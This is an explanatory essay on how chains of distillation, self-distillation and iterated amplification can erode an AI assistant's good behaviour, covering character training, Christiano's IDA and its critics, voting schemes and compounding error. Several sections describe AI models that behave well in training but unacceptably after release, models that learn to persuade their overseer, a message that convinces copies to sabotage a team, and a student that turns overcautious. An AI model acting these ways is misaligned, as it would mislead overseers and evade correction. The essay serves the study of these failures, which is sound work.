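# How chains of distillation and self-play can fail to keep an AI assistant well behaved

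## How assistants are trained on text written by other models

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that continue a text. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, which makes it good at predicting text but not yet very useful as an assistant. They then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This second stage requires examples of good answers, many of which are now written by other language models. In a process called distillation, one model, the teacher, produces answers that show the desired behaviour, and the developer trains another, the student, to reproduce them. The student can then talk with a copy of itself to produce more training data, and once trained, it can serve as the teacher for the next model.

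One full round of this process is called a generation. Over several generations, good behaviour can fade and bad habits can spread without anybody intending it. Any unintended change of this kind, whether for better or worse, is called drift. How likely it is depends on technical choices, such as which model writes the text, what instructions are in that model's prompt, and how the training measures the distance between student and teacher.

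### Probabilities, losses and judge models

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its tokens,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

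where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Behaviour is therefore a matter of frequency. A model that refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99 can slip to 0.97 without any single conversation looking odd.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to make an example answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ more probable, by lowering the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The loss includes every token of the answer, so training reinforces its slips and mannerisms as well as its substance.

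Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses pairs: a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same prompt. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two terms matters. The loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster.

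The usual measure of the difference between two models' probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$. It is zero when the two agree, and its value depends on which model comes first. If a teacher adds a safety warning to 10% of its answers and the student to 1%, forward KL, which averages over the teacher's answers, is 0.144, and reverse KL, which averages over the student's, is 0.071. As the student's rate falls to zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL levels off near 0.105. Forward KL therefore penalizes a student much more than reverse KL does for losing something the teacher does occasionally.

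A judge model is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Developers use judge models to select training data and to test the trained model, and they sometimes use the same judge for both.

### Open Character Training, step by step

AI companies disclose few details of how they shape an assistant's character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released what they describe as the first open implementation of character training, with code, data and trained models. They began by writing eleven constitutions by hand, one for each persona. Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Other personas are sarcastic, poetic or loving, one puts the flourishing of humanity first, and one is deliberately malicious, for research.

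The teacher was the model GLM 4.5 Air. Its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, contained the constitution, a statement that the assistant deeply wants to express the constitution's traits, and an order not to disclose them. The team also wrote the opening words of the teacher's private reasoning, so that it started each answer by considering how to show the traits. The teacher's answers became the chosen half of each DPO pair. The student answered the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers became the rejected half.

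Maiya and colleagues ran this with three student models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B (the last number is the size in billions of weights). The prompts came from LIMA, a general set of instructions, and from new questions written to bring out particular lines of the constitution. A larger Llama model then generated more of these questions. The data averaged about 6 million tokens for each combination of student and persona. The team added a KL penalty to the DPO loss for stability, and also a small SFT term on the chosen answers. Before training, they removed the system prompt and the reasoning from the data, so the student saw only the question and an answer in character.

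After DPO, the student wrote its own training data. In this stage, called self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher gets extra text, here the constitution in its system prompt. The team used ten prompts that asked the model to reflect on its character, for example by writing a letter to an earlier version of itself or an encyclopedia-style biography, and sampled 1,000 responses to each. In one response, a nonchalant Llama model made up a new expansion of its name and listed eight guiding principles.

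Another 2,000 texts were ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model. The software swapped the user and assistant roles at each turn, so the model always spoke as the assistant. In half of the conversations the copies had complete freedom, and in the other half they were invited to reflect. Shorter conversations lacked variety, and longer ones more often became too esoteric to follow. The training ended with SFT on all 12,000 texts, about 8 million tokens.

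To test how firmly the character held, the team had the original model, before character training, answer a question, and then had the trained model respond to "Tell me more". A separate classifier tried to identify the persona from that second answer. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after the full procedure for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. Without the self-written data, the models slipped back more often into the ordinary helpful tone of the first answer. A judge model also rated the fully trained versions more coherent than the DPO-only versions in 75% to 88% of comparisons.

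The students also grew more alike. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits by how readily each model adopted them when given a choice of two. The average correlation between the three students' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge for the coherence and trait tests, so its preferences could have influenced both the training data and the scores. The team warns of this circularity and recommends human raters. Training also left general ability less intact than the summary suggests. The malicious persona lost the most, which was largely to be expected because its constitution calls for misleading answers. But benevolent constitutions also had side effects that were not written into them. On TruthfulQA, a test built from questions that invite common falsehoods, Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.9%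 with the flourishing constitution and to 47.4% with the loving one, with standard errors near 1.2 points. The same two models gained more than ten points on another test, WinoGrande.

### Older and newer ways of copying a constitution

The idea of moving a prompt into a model's weights is older. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, placed fourteen model conversations, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, in front of every user's text. That uses up space and computing time, so they trained the model to give without the prompt the probabilities it would have given with it. They called this context distillation, with the loss

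$$L(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $X$ ordinary text from a large corpus. It differs from simply training on the prompt. With the numbers 1 to 63 in front of it, a model expects 64 next; a model trained on that list has no reason to begin a blank page with 64.

Context distillation lowered toxicity in the larger models about as much as the prompt did, though paid raters slightly preferred the prompted versions. Askell and colleagues said one might apply the method repeatedly, which they compared to giving a model a long-term memory or "pseudo-identity".

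A year later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model criticise its own answers against written principles and revise them, then trained it on the revisions. Next, the model compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices determined the scores in a round of reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more frequent. No human labelled any answer as harmful or harmless. Paid workers rated the results as equal to or better than those from training on human harmlessness labels. However, people had trained the starting model to be helpful, so the process still relied on human judgement at an earlier step.

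The newest variant turns the order of events round: the student writes, and the teacher marks. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted agents that prefer a safe reward to a long shot, yet still accept a plainly good bet. An agent of this kind takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. The student answers an open-ended question about some risky decision. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, then computes how probable it would have found each token of that answer. The training signal for each token is

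$$\hat r_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid c,x,y_{<t}),$$

with $\pi_T$ the teacher and $c$ the constitution. Averaged over many answers this estimates the reverse KL, and training pushes it down.

In the test, the students chose from menus of gambles in a format that was not in their training. Each score below is the share of choices that fit the target attitude, using the best of twelve constitutions for that model. Picking the best constitution on the same test slightly inflates the students' scores.

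| Model | Before training | Student after training | Teacher with the constitution in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.443 | 0.537 | 0.846 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.097 | 0.856 | 0.873 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.187 | 0.393 | 0.858 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.138 | 0.905 | 0.878 |

All four models follow the constitution when it is in the prompt. On these menus, only the two Gemma students learned to follow it nearly as well without the prompt. Their adherence changed little over the first few million tokens and then rose sharply, so a short trial run would have missed the effect. The trainable add-on covered fewer of the Qwen models' layers, which may explain part of the gap between them and the Gemma students.

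The divergence between student and teacher on the training questions did not predict which student would fail to match its teacher on the menus. At the end of training, it was about 0.012 per token for the best Qwen3.8-27B student and 0.021 for the best Gemma-4-31B student. These figures are not strictly comparable across model families, but the Qwen student was the one that failed, even though it had apparently come closer to its teacher in training. As a side effect, all four models also became more inclined to choose an immediate reward over a later one, although the constitution contained no instruction to do so.

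According to *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024), the prompted teacher is the theoretical upper limit for a student trained by context distillation. In practice, the best Qwen students outscored their own teachers when Dhoot and colleagues reworded the gambles or embedded them in a larger task. A chain of distillations can also change the limit, because each new generation may receive the prompt again in addition to what it has already learned.

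### From a pipeline to a chain

Open Character Training is already a chain of two steps. The student learns from GLM, then from text it writes itself with the constitution in its prompt. The finished models are public, so anyone can use one as the next teacher. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies the tightest form of this loop, in which the updated student serves as teacher in the next training step. Paul Christiano's iterated scheme repeats distillation deliberately and strengthens the teacher between rounds.

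Two design choices matter for everything that can go wrong in such a chain. One concerns the weights. Let $D_n$ be the data that generation $n$ writes. Then the next generation is either

$$\theta_{n+1}=\mathrm{Train}(\theta_0,D_n)\quad\text{(restarted)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\theta_{n+1}=\mathrm{Train}(\theta_n,D_n)\quad\text{(continued)}.$$

In restarted training, every student begins from the same original weights, so it can acquire a fault only through the data. In continued training, the student also keeps the accumulated changes to the weights, including those that affect subjects the new data don't cover. Continued training can therefore preserve both good traits and damage that don't appear in the new data.

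The other choice is whose text the student trains on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write the two cases of self-distillation as follows, with $f$ for the extra text that only the teacher has:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{off}}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,f)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{on}}=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

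Off-policy training uses text written by the teacher, so the student sees good answers from start to finish and never practises recovering from its own bad starts. In on-policy training, the teacher corrects mistakes in text that the student has just written. This method does little to teach good behaviour that the student never attempts.

The two formulas also differ in the direction of the KL divergence, which is forward in the first and reverse in the second, so comparing them changes two things at once. The two can be varied separately. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to play fictional characters. It trains on the student's own text but mixes both directions, using reverse KL where the teacher is confident of the next token and forward KL where it is not.

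Xu and colleagues' model, with 7 billion weights, scored 3.51 out of 5 on a test of role-play, against 3.27 for a student that learned off-policy from a teacher ten times larger. They conclude that training a student on text it writes itself matters more than the size of the teacher. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because their method included other improvements, and the version restricted to reverse KL scored 3.38. Their teacher is a running average of the student's weights, so it follows the student slowly and falls between a frozen teacher and a fully recursive one.

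### What it would mean to preserve good behaviour

A developer may report that the fifth generation behaves as well as the first. The easiest version of this claim to check is that average behaviour is the same, which can be tested by scoring both generations' answers to a fixed set of prompts and comparing the means. Most published results are of this type, including nearly all of the numbers above.

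Two models can have the same average score and still behave very differently in rare cases, so the average is close to useless as a safeguard when those cases cause serious harm. Suppose a situation comes up once in 10,000 conversations, and the first generation always handles it well while the fifth never does. Their averages would differ by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A test of 500 random prompts, the number Maiya and colleagues used to check their personas under pressure, has about a 5% chance of including even one such case.

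A third and stronger meaning is that the model behaves well for the same reasons, in the sense that its behaviour depends on the same features of the situation. This makes no claim about the model's inner life. One student might refuse to help with poison because people would die, and another because the word "poison" appears, but both would give the same answers on a test full of questions about poison.

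Dhoot and colleagues found a very similar problem. Models trained on worked answers in menu format could choose well from menus, but when asked to divide a budget without a menu, they often repeated the format of their training answers and put the whole sum on the gamble. The Gemma-4-31B student failed differently. It matched its teacher on the standard menus, but on a set of questions where the gamble was the right choice, it answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. It had apparently learned to be cautious without learning the degree of caution the constitution described.

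This sense of preservation is the hardest to secure because the training data no longer includes the constitution. The teacher's answer depended on a written principle and, in Open Character Training, on a passage of reasoning about it. The student has to infer a reason from the answers alone, and several reasons may fit.

### Where a fault can enter

- The constitution. It can leave out a case, and its phrasing matters: on all four models of Dhoot and colleagues, statements of identity worked better than rules of procedure.
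- The teacher. It may follow the constitution imperfectly, or mix habits of its own into the answers.
- The prompts. Behaviour that no prompt calls for leaves no trace in the data.
- The selection of data. A filter or judge model can favour the wrong answers, or discard the rare good ones.
- The training loss. DPO rewards a gap between two answers, and reverse KL tolerates the loss of infrequent behaviour.
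- The student. It can learn a cruder rule than the teacher's, or change in ways that nobody trained for.
- The student's own writing. In self-reflections and in conversations between copies, no person supplies a correction.
- The hand-over. Continued training passes on changes in the weights along with the data.
- The test before the hand-over. It can miss rare failures, and a judge model related to the teacher may share its blind spots.

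## The argument that good behaviour is inherited, and its objections

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked on the problem at OpenAI, has argued that good behaviour need not wear away over many generations of models, even though faults can enter at many places. In his scheme, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), each new model is more capable than the last, and he hopes that each would also remain as well behaved as the person who started the chain.

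### Delegating to copies

Suppose a person, H, has trained a model, A[0], to do office work the way H would. A[0] is no cleverer than H, but it is fast, and H can run many copies at once. To plan a conference, H might ask one copy to compare venues, another to draft a budget and another to check the speakers' travel, then combine the answers. H and the copies together are slower and more expensive than A[0], but they make better decisions. Christiano calls this step capability amplification, and the combined system is Amplify(H, A[0]).

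The developer then trains a new model, A[1], to give the team's answers directly. This is distillation, with the whole team as the teacher. Next, H works with copies of A[1], and the process repeats:

$$A[n+1]=\mathrm{Distil}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H,A[n])).$$

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano compared this with a program that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network suggests promising moves, a slow search uses the suggestions to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict the result of the search. The rules of Go determine who has won, but there is no such rule for good advice. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) explain in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that a human has to take part because the only standard for a good answer is how that person picks the subquestions and combines the results.

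### The induction

In this debate, an agent is aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. It can be aligned and still book the wrong train. Christiano has said that IDA is meant to rule out intentional catastrophes, and that avoiding honest mistakes is a separate problem. The argument has three premises:

- Start: A[0] is aligned.
- Amplification: if A[n] is aligned, then H with many copies of A[n] forms an aligned system that is more capable than A[n].
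- Distillation: a student trained on that system's answers is aligned too.

If all three are true, every model in the chain is aligned, however long the chain. This is mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for zero and showing that each case implies the next. But if each round preserves alignment only approximately, the small losses may add up.

Christiano and colleagues tested a simple version of the scheme on five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where a number ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 numbers is repeated up to 64 times. A hand-written program took the place of H and split questions into easier ones, for example turning one about 64 repetitions into two about 32. The model began by answering at random, learned the easiest questions, and then used its answers to those to learn harder ones.

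A model trained by iterated amplification learned almost as fast as one given the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved problems. So a model can become more capable this way without being given the correct answers. The experiment could not test whether alignment survives, because the model tracked shuffled numbers and had no user to mislead. Christiano and colleagues add that it does not show whether people can split up real tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) called the idea very preliminary, with experiments only on "simple toy algorithmic domains".

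### Aligned for which tasks?

Stuart Armstrong, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), objected that "preserve alignment" is not a valid concept. An agent is aligned for certain tasks and with certain powers. A spam filter is harmless as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] does and P[n] the courses of action open to it. Armstrong grants that some process could probably secure this:

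$$A[n]\text{ aligned on }(T[n],P[n])\;\Rightarrow\;A[n+1]\text{ aligned on }(T[n],P[n]).$$

But A[n+1] is supposed to do more than A[n], so the induction needs a stronger statement:

$$A[n]\text{ aligned on }(T[n],P[n])\;\Rightarrow\;A[n+1]\text{ aligned on }(T[n+1],P[n+1]).$$

The starting premise fails if we try to close the gap by requiring every agent to be aligned on all tasks and with any powers. A[0] imitates a human, and Armstrong points out that even humans act against their own interests in some circumstances.

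Dividing the work among copies makes this worse. Armstrong asks whether an AI may kill a pigeon. The answer depends on whether the pigeon is a common one in an overrun city or the last male of its species, and a copy that sees only its own small task may not know which. Giving every copy the full context would solve this, but the work would no longer be divided into small, safe pieces.

Christiano's answer is to pass on corrigibility, which does not depend on a list of tasks. He calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with the person it works for by being honest, volunteering useful information, following instructions and leaving that person in control. An agent can do all of this on a task it has never seen. Armstrong had worked mainly from Ajeya Cotra's summary of IDA, and a commenter on his post regretted that the summary left out corrigibility, which is central to how Christiano expects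 the scheme to work.

Christiano also claims that corrigibility is a stable target. A nearly corrigible agent would want its overseer to find and fix its remaining faults, so small errors would shrink from round to round. He describes a broad "basin of attraction" around corrigibility, which means the agent only has to start close to it. If he is right, the premises only have to hold approximately.

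This reply answers Armstrong's formal objection only if corrigibility is a single property that a model can learn on small tasks and carry over to large ones. Correction also depends on somebody noticing the fault, and an agent's reasons for an action are hard to observe. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen notes that the original concept of corrigibility doesn't include a tendency to become more corrigible. It lets engineers keep improving the agent's other properties. Christiano's version differs because it is supposed to follow from an agent's wish for its overseer's approval.

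Christiano has been open about his doubts. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Half of the money went to Wei Dai for discussing how hard it would be to learn corrigibility in small pieces. In the comments, Christiano wrote that corrigibility probably makes sense and is easy enough to learn, but that this is "far from certain". He was even less confident that training could prevent catastrophic failures in situations unlike those in the training data.

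### Good members and a bad committee

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted the amplification premise. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese letters by following a rulebook. The whole system handles Chinese, but the man cannot use it to order his favourite dish because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Yudkowsky worried that IDA would put every copy in this man's position. If no copy sees how its subtask contributes to the result, its good intentions cannot affect the result.

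His test case involved agents who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra. He asked how a series of these agents could invent a calculus-based method for training neural networks. They might do it by carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understands. In that case, the program's goals are the ones that matter.

Christiano replied that he had never relied on the idea that a system of aligned parts is aligned. He thinks misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation (searching for whatever scores best by some measure). He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful search, and that the scheme fails if they do.

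In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives an example of how this could happen. A team asks one copy "What does the user want?" and then asks another which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question looks harmless, but together they create a system that maximises a guess about the user's wishes and may no longer change course when the user objects. He concludes that H would need to be sensible and also know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and he calls this an open theoretical problem.

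Armstrong describes another way the committee could go wrong, even without bad intentions at the start. H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good. Distillation then favours whatever produces plans that H accepts quickly. After a few rounds, the models could become very good at persuading H. By then H would depend on them for summaries and forecasts, including forecasts of what might go wrong.

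Christiano's reply does more to narrow the amplification premise than to defend it. The narrower premise is that people can divide up hard problems without setting off a harmful search. Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether difficult thinking can be broken into simple steps, and he hoped to settle this with experiments on concrete tasks. The shuffling problems do not settle it, because a programmer already knew how to divide them. Yudkowsky also had a broader objection. He thought the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence.

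### What a student learns from the team's answers

One commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought that making the distillation step safe was the hardest part of the approach. The student is trained on the team's answers, but it does not have to reach them as the team did. Christiano and colleagues say that the division into subquestions serves only to produce training data, and that the student may find a completely different method. This makes the student fast, but any safety that came from the team's way of working, such as H looking over each sub-answer, is lost unless the student happens to learn something equivalent.

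A student can therefore behave like its teacher but for different reasons, as with the model that refuses only when it sees the word "poison". In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger describes the dangerous case, a model that performs well on its training data but behaves unacceptably on some input after release. Training cannot correct this behaviour if the training data never includes that input.

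Yudkowsky argued that it is much easier to verify that a program solves a Rubik's Cube than to verify that it does nothing else, such as making the computer's memory emit phone signals. He accepted that a perfect imitation of a good person would avoid this difficulty, since it would have exactly that person's properties. But perfect imitation is hard to achieve, and the safety of an imperfect copy depends on how it differs from the original. A copy that is like the original but slightly less clever is probably still safe. A copy that merely fools human observers could differ in any way they are unable to notice.

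Christiano did not expect perfect imitation either, and he proposed two additional safeguards. In the first, which he calls informed oversight, the overseer would be more capable than the student and have some access to its internal computations, so it could evaluate both the answer and why the student gave it. The second is to train for the worst case. In adversarial training, for instance, a person or program searches for inputs on which the model fails, and these failures become new training examples.

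Both safeguards directly address the distillation premise, but neither is a finished method. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried the second on a small scale. The task was to filter out text completions in which somebody gets hurt, and people searched for failures using a special tool. Such a search can reveal failures, but if it finds none, the model may still fail on an input nobody tried. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano is optimistic about adversarial training, formal verification and inspecting models' internal workings, while MIRI is pessimistic about them. He told Yudkowsky that if either informed oversight or reliable training proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

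### Three copies and a vote

In capability amplification, a team combines many answers, so it has many chances to include a bad one. To address this, Christiano proposes reliability amplification, which uses several copies to do the same job more dependably than one. In his version, three copies talk for a while, each proposes an action, and each then votes for all the proposals it approves of.

Take the simplest case, a question with one right answer, on which each copy errs with probability $p$. The majority is wrong if at least two copies are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

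$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3.$$

For $p=0.05$, that is about 0.7%, a sevenfold improvement. If the copies always make the same errors, voting leaves the error rate at 5%.

Copies of one model will usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose all three copies fail together in 1% of cases, their other errors are independent, and each copy still fails 5% of the time overall. The vote then fails about 1.5% of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring this below 1%.

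Voting can even do harm. If a question is so misleading that each copy gets it wrong 80% of the time, the majority gets it wrong almost 90% of the time. A few such questions can exist even when the average error rate is 5%.

Voting also has to lower the failure rate by more than combining answers raises it. Suppose H needs ten sub-answers and a single wrong one ruins the result. The table gives the failure rate of the whole task.

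| Errors of each copy | Vote on each sub-answer | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, independent | 0.7% wrong | 7.0% fail |
| 5%, identical across copies | 5% wrong | 40% fail |
| 1%, independent | 0.03% wrong | 0.3% fail |

Even after voting, the team is less reliable than a single copy was on a single question if the independent error rate is 5%, but more reliable if it is 1%. The break-even point in this example is about 3.5%. Christiano concluded more generally that combining voting with amplification improves reliability when the initial error rate is low enough, provided that voting shrinks small errors faster than in proportion and amplification only multiplies them by a constant.

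Real tasks are harder than this, because many have no single right answer. Christiano gives the example of a task with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If copies with different good answers cannot recognise each other's as good, voting never gets the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need to be about equally capable, or one clever, hostile copy could win over the other two.

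In his criticism of IDA, Luca Rade grants that H is faultless, that voting works as intended and that the copies do not conspire. He then considers an error so subtle that even a well-meaning agent would not recognise it. All the copies share the error, so voting cannot remove it. The next team uses thousands of copies, and the error turns up in many different subtasks, all of which feed into the next round of training.

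Rade expects such errors because a student does not have access to everything its teacher's decisions depended on. H might refuse a request because of something H remembers. The student is given only the request and the refusal, so it will learn to associate the refusal with something in the request. Character training has the same problem when developers remove the constitution from the data. According to Rade, Christiano regards this as a general difficulty of machine learning, not one specific to IDA. Even if that is true, the problem would still recur in every round of a chain.

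Reliability amplification cannot resolve Rade's objection, since a vote corrects only errors on which the voters disagree. Corrigibility does not help much either if nobody can tell that something needs correcting. Informed oversight might help, but Rade doubts that a human could follow the reasoning of more capable models well enough. However, Rade assumes more than he shows. Copying an error a thousand times makes a task more likely to contain it somewhere, as in the second row of the table, but does not by itself make the error worse. It would take experiments to find out whether the next student then learns a stronger form of it.

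### Keeping attacks away from the copies

Some failures are caused deliberately. *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might convince one copy of an agent that it should sabotage the team. If so, ten copies that read the same argument will all be convinced, so a vote among them will not prevent the sabotage.

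Christiano's proposal, security amplification, is that no copy should ever read the whole message. The team divides every question into simpler ones, and continues until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. To make "simple" precise, he imagines a person who makes up questions at random by any method that is not actively malicious. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that this person produces question $Q$, its complexity is

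$$k(Q)=-\log\mu(Q).$$

The team is safer than its members if it can always divide questions into pieces simpler than the simplest attack on one member. Christiano estimates that ten people could test about two million random questions a year. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions included no attack on a careful overseer, and quite unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$. He does not know at what number between the two attacks would start to appear.

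This protection makes the team less capable. If nobody on a team translating French can read a full sentence, the team will translate badly, and after enough rounds it may only be able to suggest using a dictionary. Christiano accepts such losses if the team can still gain new knowledge through reasoning, for instance by learning to use the dictionary.

One of the prize-winning comments on *Prize for probable problems* argued that the team as a whole would remain vulnerable. A system that can answer general questions can probably also be made to run any computer program. An attacker could write a message that leads the team through a harmful computation, even though each step looks innocent to the copy that performs it. The team might also find the attack harder to notice because each copy sees so little. Security amplification therefore protects individual copies from persuasion, but it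 doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection and may strengthen it, because it deliberately prevents any copy from seeing the whole task.

### How present-day chains differ

The chains that developers actually build resemble IDA in their repeated distillation, but usually no human takes part in each round. In Open Character Training, people wrote the constitutions and models wrote the answers. Self-distillation with a constitution $c$ in the prompt reduces Christiano's recursion to

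$$A[n+1]=\mathrm{Distil}(A[n]\text{ with }c).$$

To save human effort, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate H's decisions and used it to produce the training data. But that model kept learning from new decisions by H, because the sub-answers H received changed as the student improved. By contrast, a constitution written once is not updated when the model begins to misread it.

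Armstrong's objection applies less strongly to these chains. If the fifth generation answers the same kinds of question as the first, with the same tools, it only has to be aligned on the old tasks, so the weaker of his two statements is enough. That statement is no longer enough when a developer gives the new model more tools or lets it work for longer without supervision.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model when the helper directly provides its training signal. A student trained to score well with a judge model, for example, is rewarded for finding inputs that the judge misjudges. IDA might avoid this danger, since in the best case its designers could steer training away from inputs that might cause the helpers to make mistakes.

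The biggest difference is in the overseer used for distillation. Christiano wanted the overseer in every round to be more capable than the student and able to inspect its internal workings, so that it could catch a student that gave the right answers for the wrong reasons. In self-distillation, the overseer is the same model as the student with a longer prompt, so it is likely to miss the same things.

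## Errors that compound within a conversation and across generations

The term "compounding error" covers two processes. Within a conversation, a model's small mistake becomes part of the text it has to continue, which makes further mistakes more likely until the conversation ends. Across generations, a student model learns its teacher's faults, adds some of its own and then becomes the next teacher, so the faults can last as long as the chain does. A remedy for mistakes within a conversation may not correct faults inherited from the teacher.

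### How one slip spoils the rest

The mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's demonstrations. SFT on a teacher's answers is imitation learning in which each action is a token. Suppose a student learns to drive by copying someone who always stays in the middle of the lane. It has never seen what to do at the edge of the road, so if it drifts there, it will probably make another mistake.

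Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task, and let $\epsilon$ be the student's error rate in the situations that the expert gets into. If each step costs at most 1, the total expected cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\epsilon.$$

The chance that the student ever leaves the expert's path is at most $T\epsilon$. After that it may get every remaining step wrong, up to $T$ steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of extra mistakes would be only $T\epsilon$.

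Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the growth really is quadratic at first. A student predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, with error rate $\epsilon$ as long as the previous item is correct. When it has to rely on its own predictions, the expected number of mistakes can reach

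$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12.$$

If one slip makes every later prediction wrong until another slip happens to cancel it, an error rate of 0.1% leads to about 4.7 mistakes in 100 items and about 284 in 1,000. If slips did not carry forward, the same rate would lead to about 0.1 and 1.

Errors usually do less damage in ordinary text, where a misspelt word rarely ruins a page. Still, *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic worst case for language models that learn from a teacher's text. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, warn that one early mistake in a long interaction can derail everything after it. If an assistant wrongly agrees with a user in its second reply, it then has to continue a kind of conversation that never appears in a well-behaved teacher's examples.

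### Showing the learner how to recover

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then does the task itself, and the expert records the right action for every situation the student encountered. The student trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

If $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the student's own situations, the bound becomes

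$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{expert})+uT\epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. When one wrong action can ruin the whole task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the quadratic growth returns.

For an assistant, $u$ depends on the kind of mistake. A curt first sentence does little harm, because the rest of the answer can be friendly. But once an assistant has explained how to make a poison, it can't undo that with anything it says later.

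Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A student that trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the student never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., a student trained only on an expert's demonstrations often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further away and so never showed how to get free. DAgger helped less with handwriting recognition, where it raised the share of correctly read letters from 83.6% to 85.5%. The gain was probably smaller because a misread letter changes only a small part of what the student sees next.

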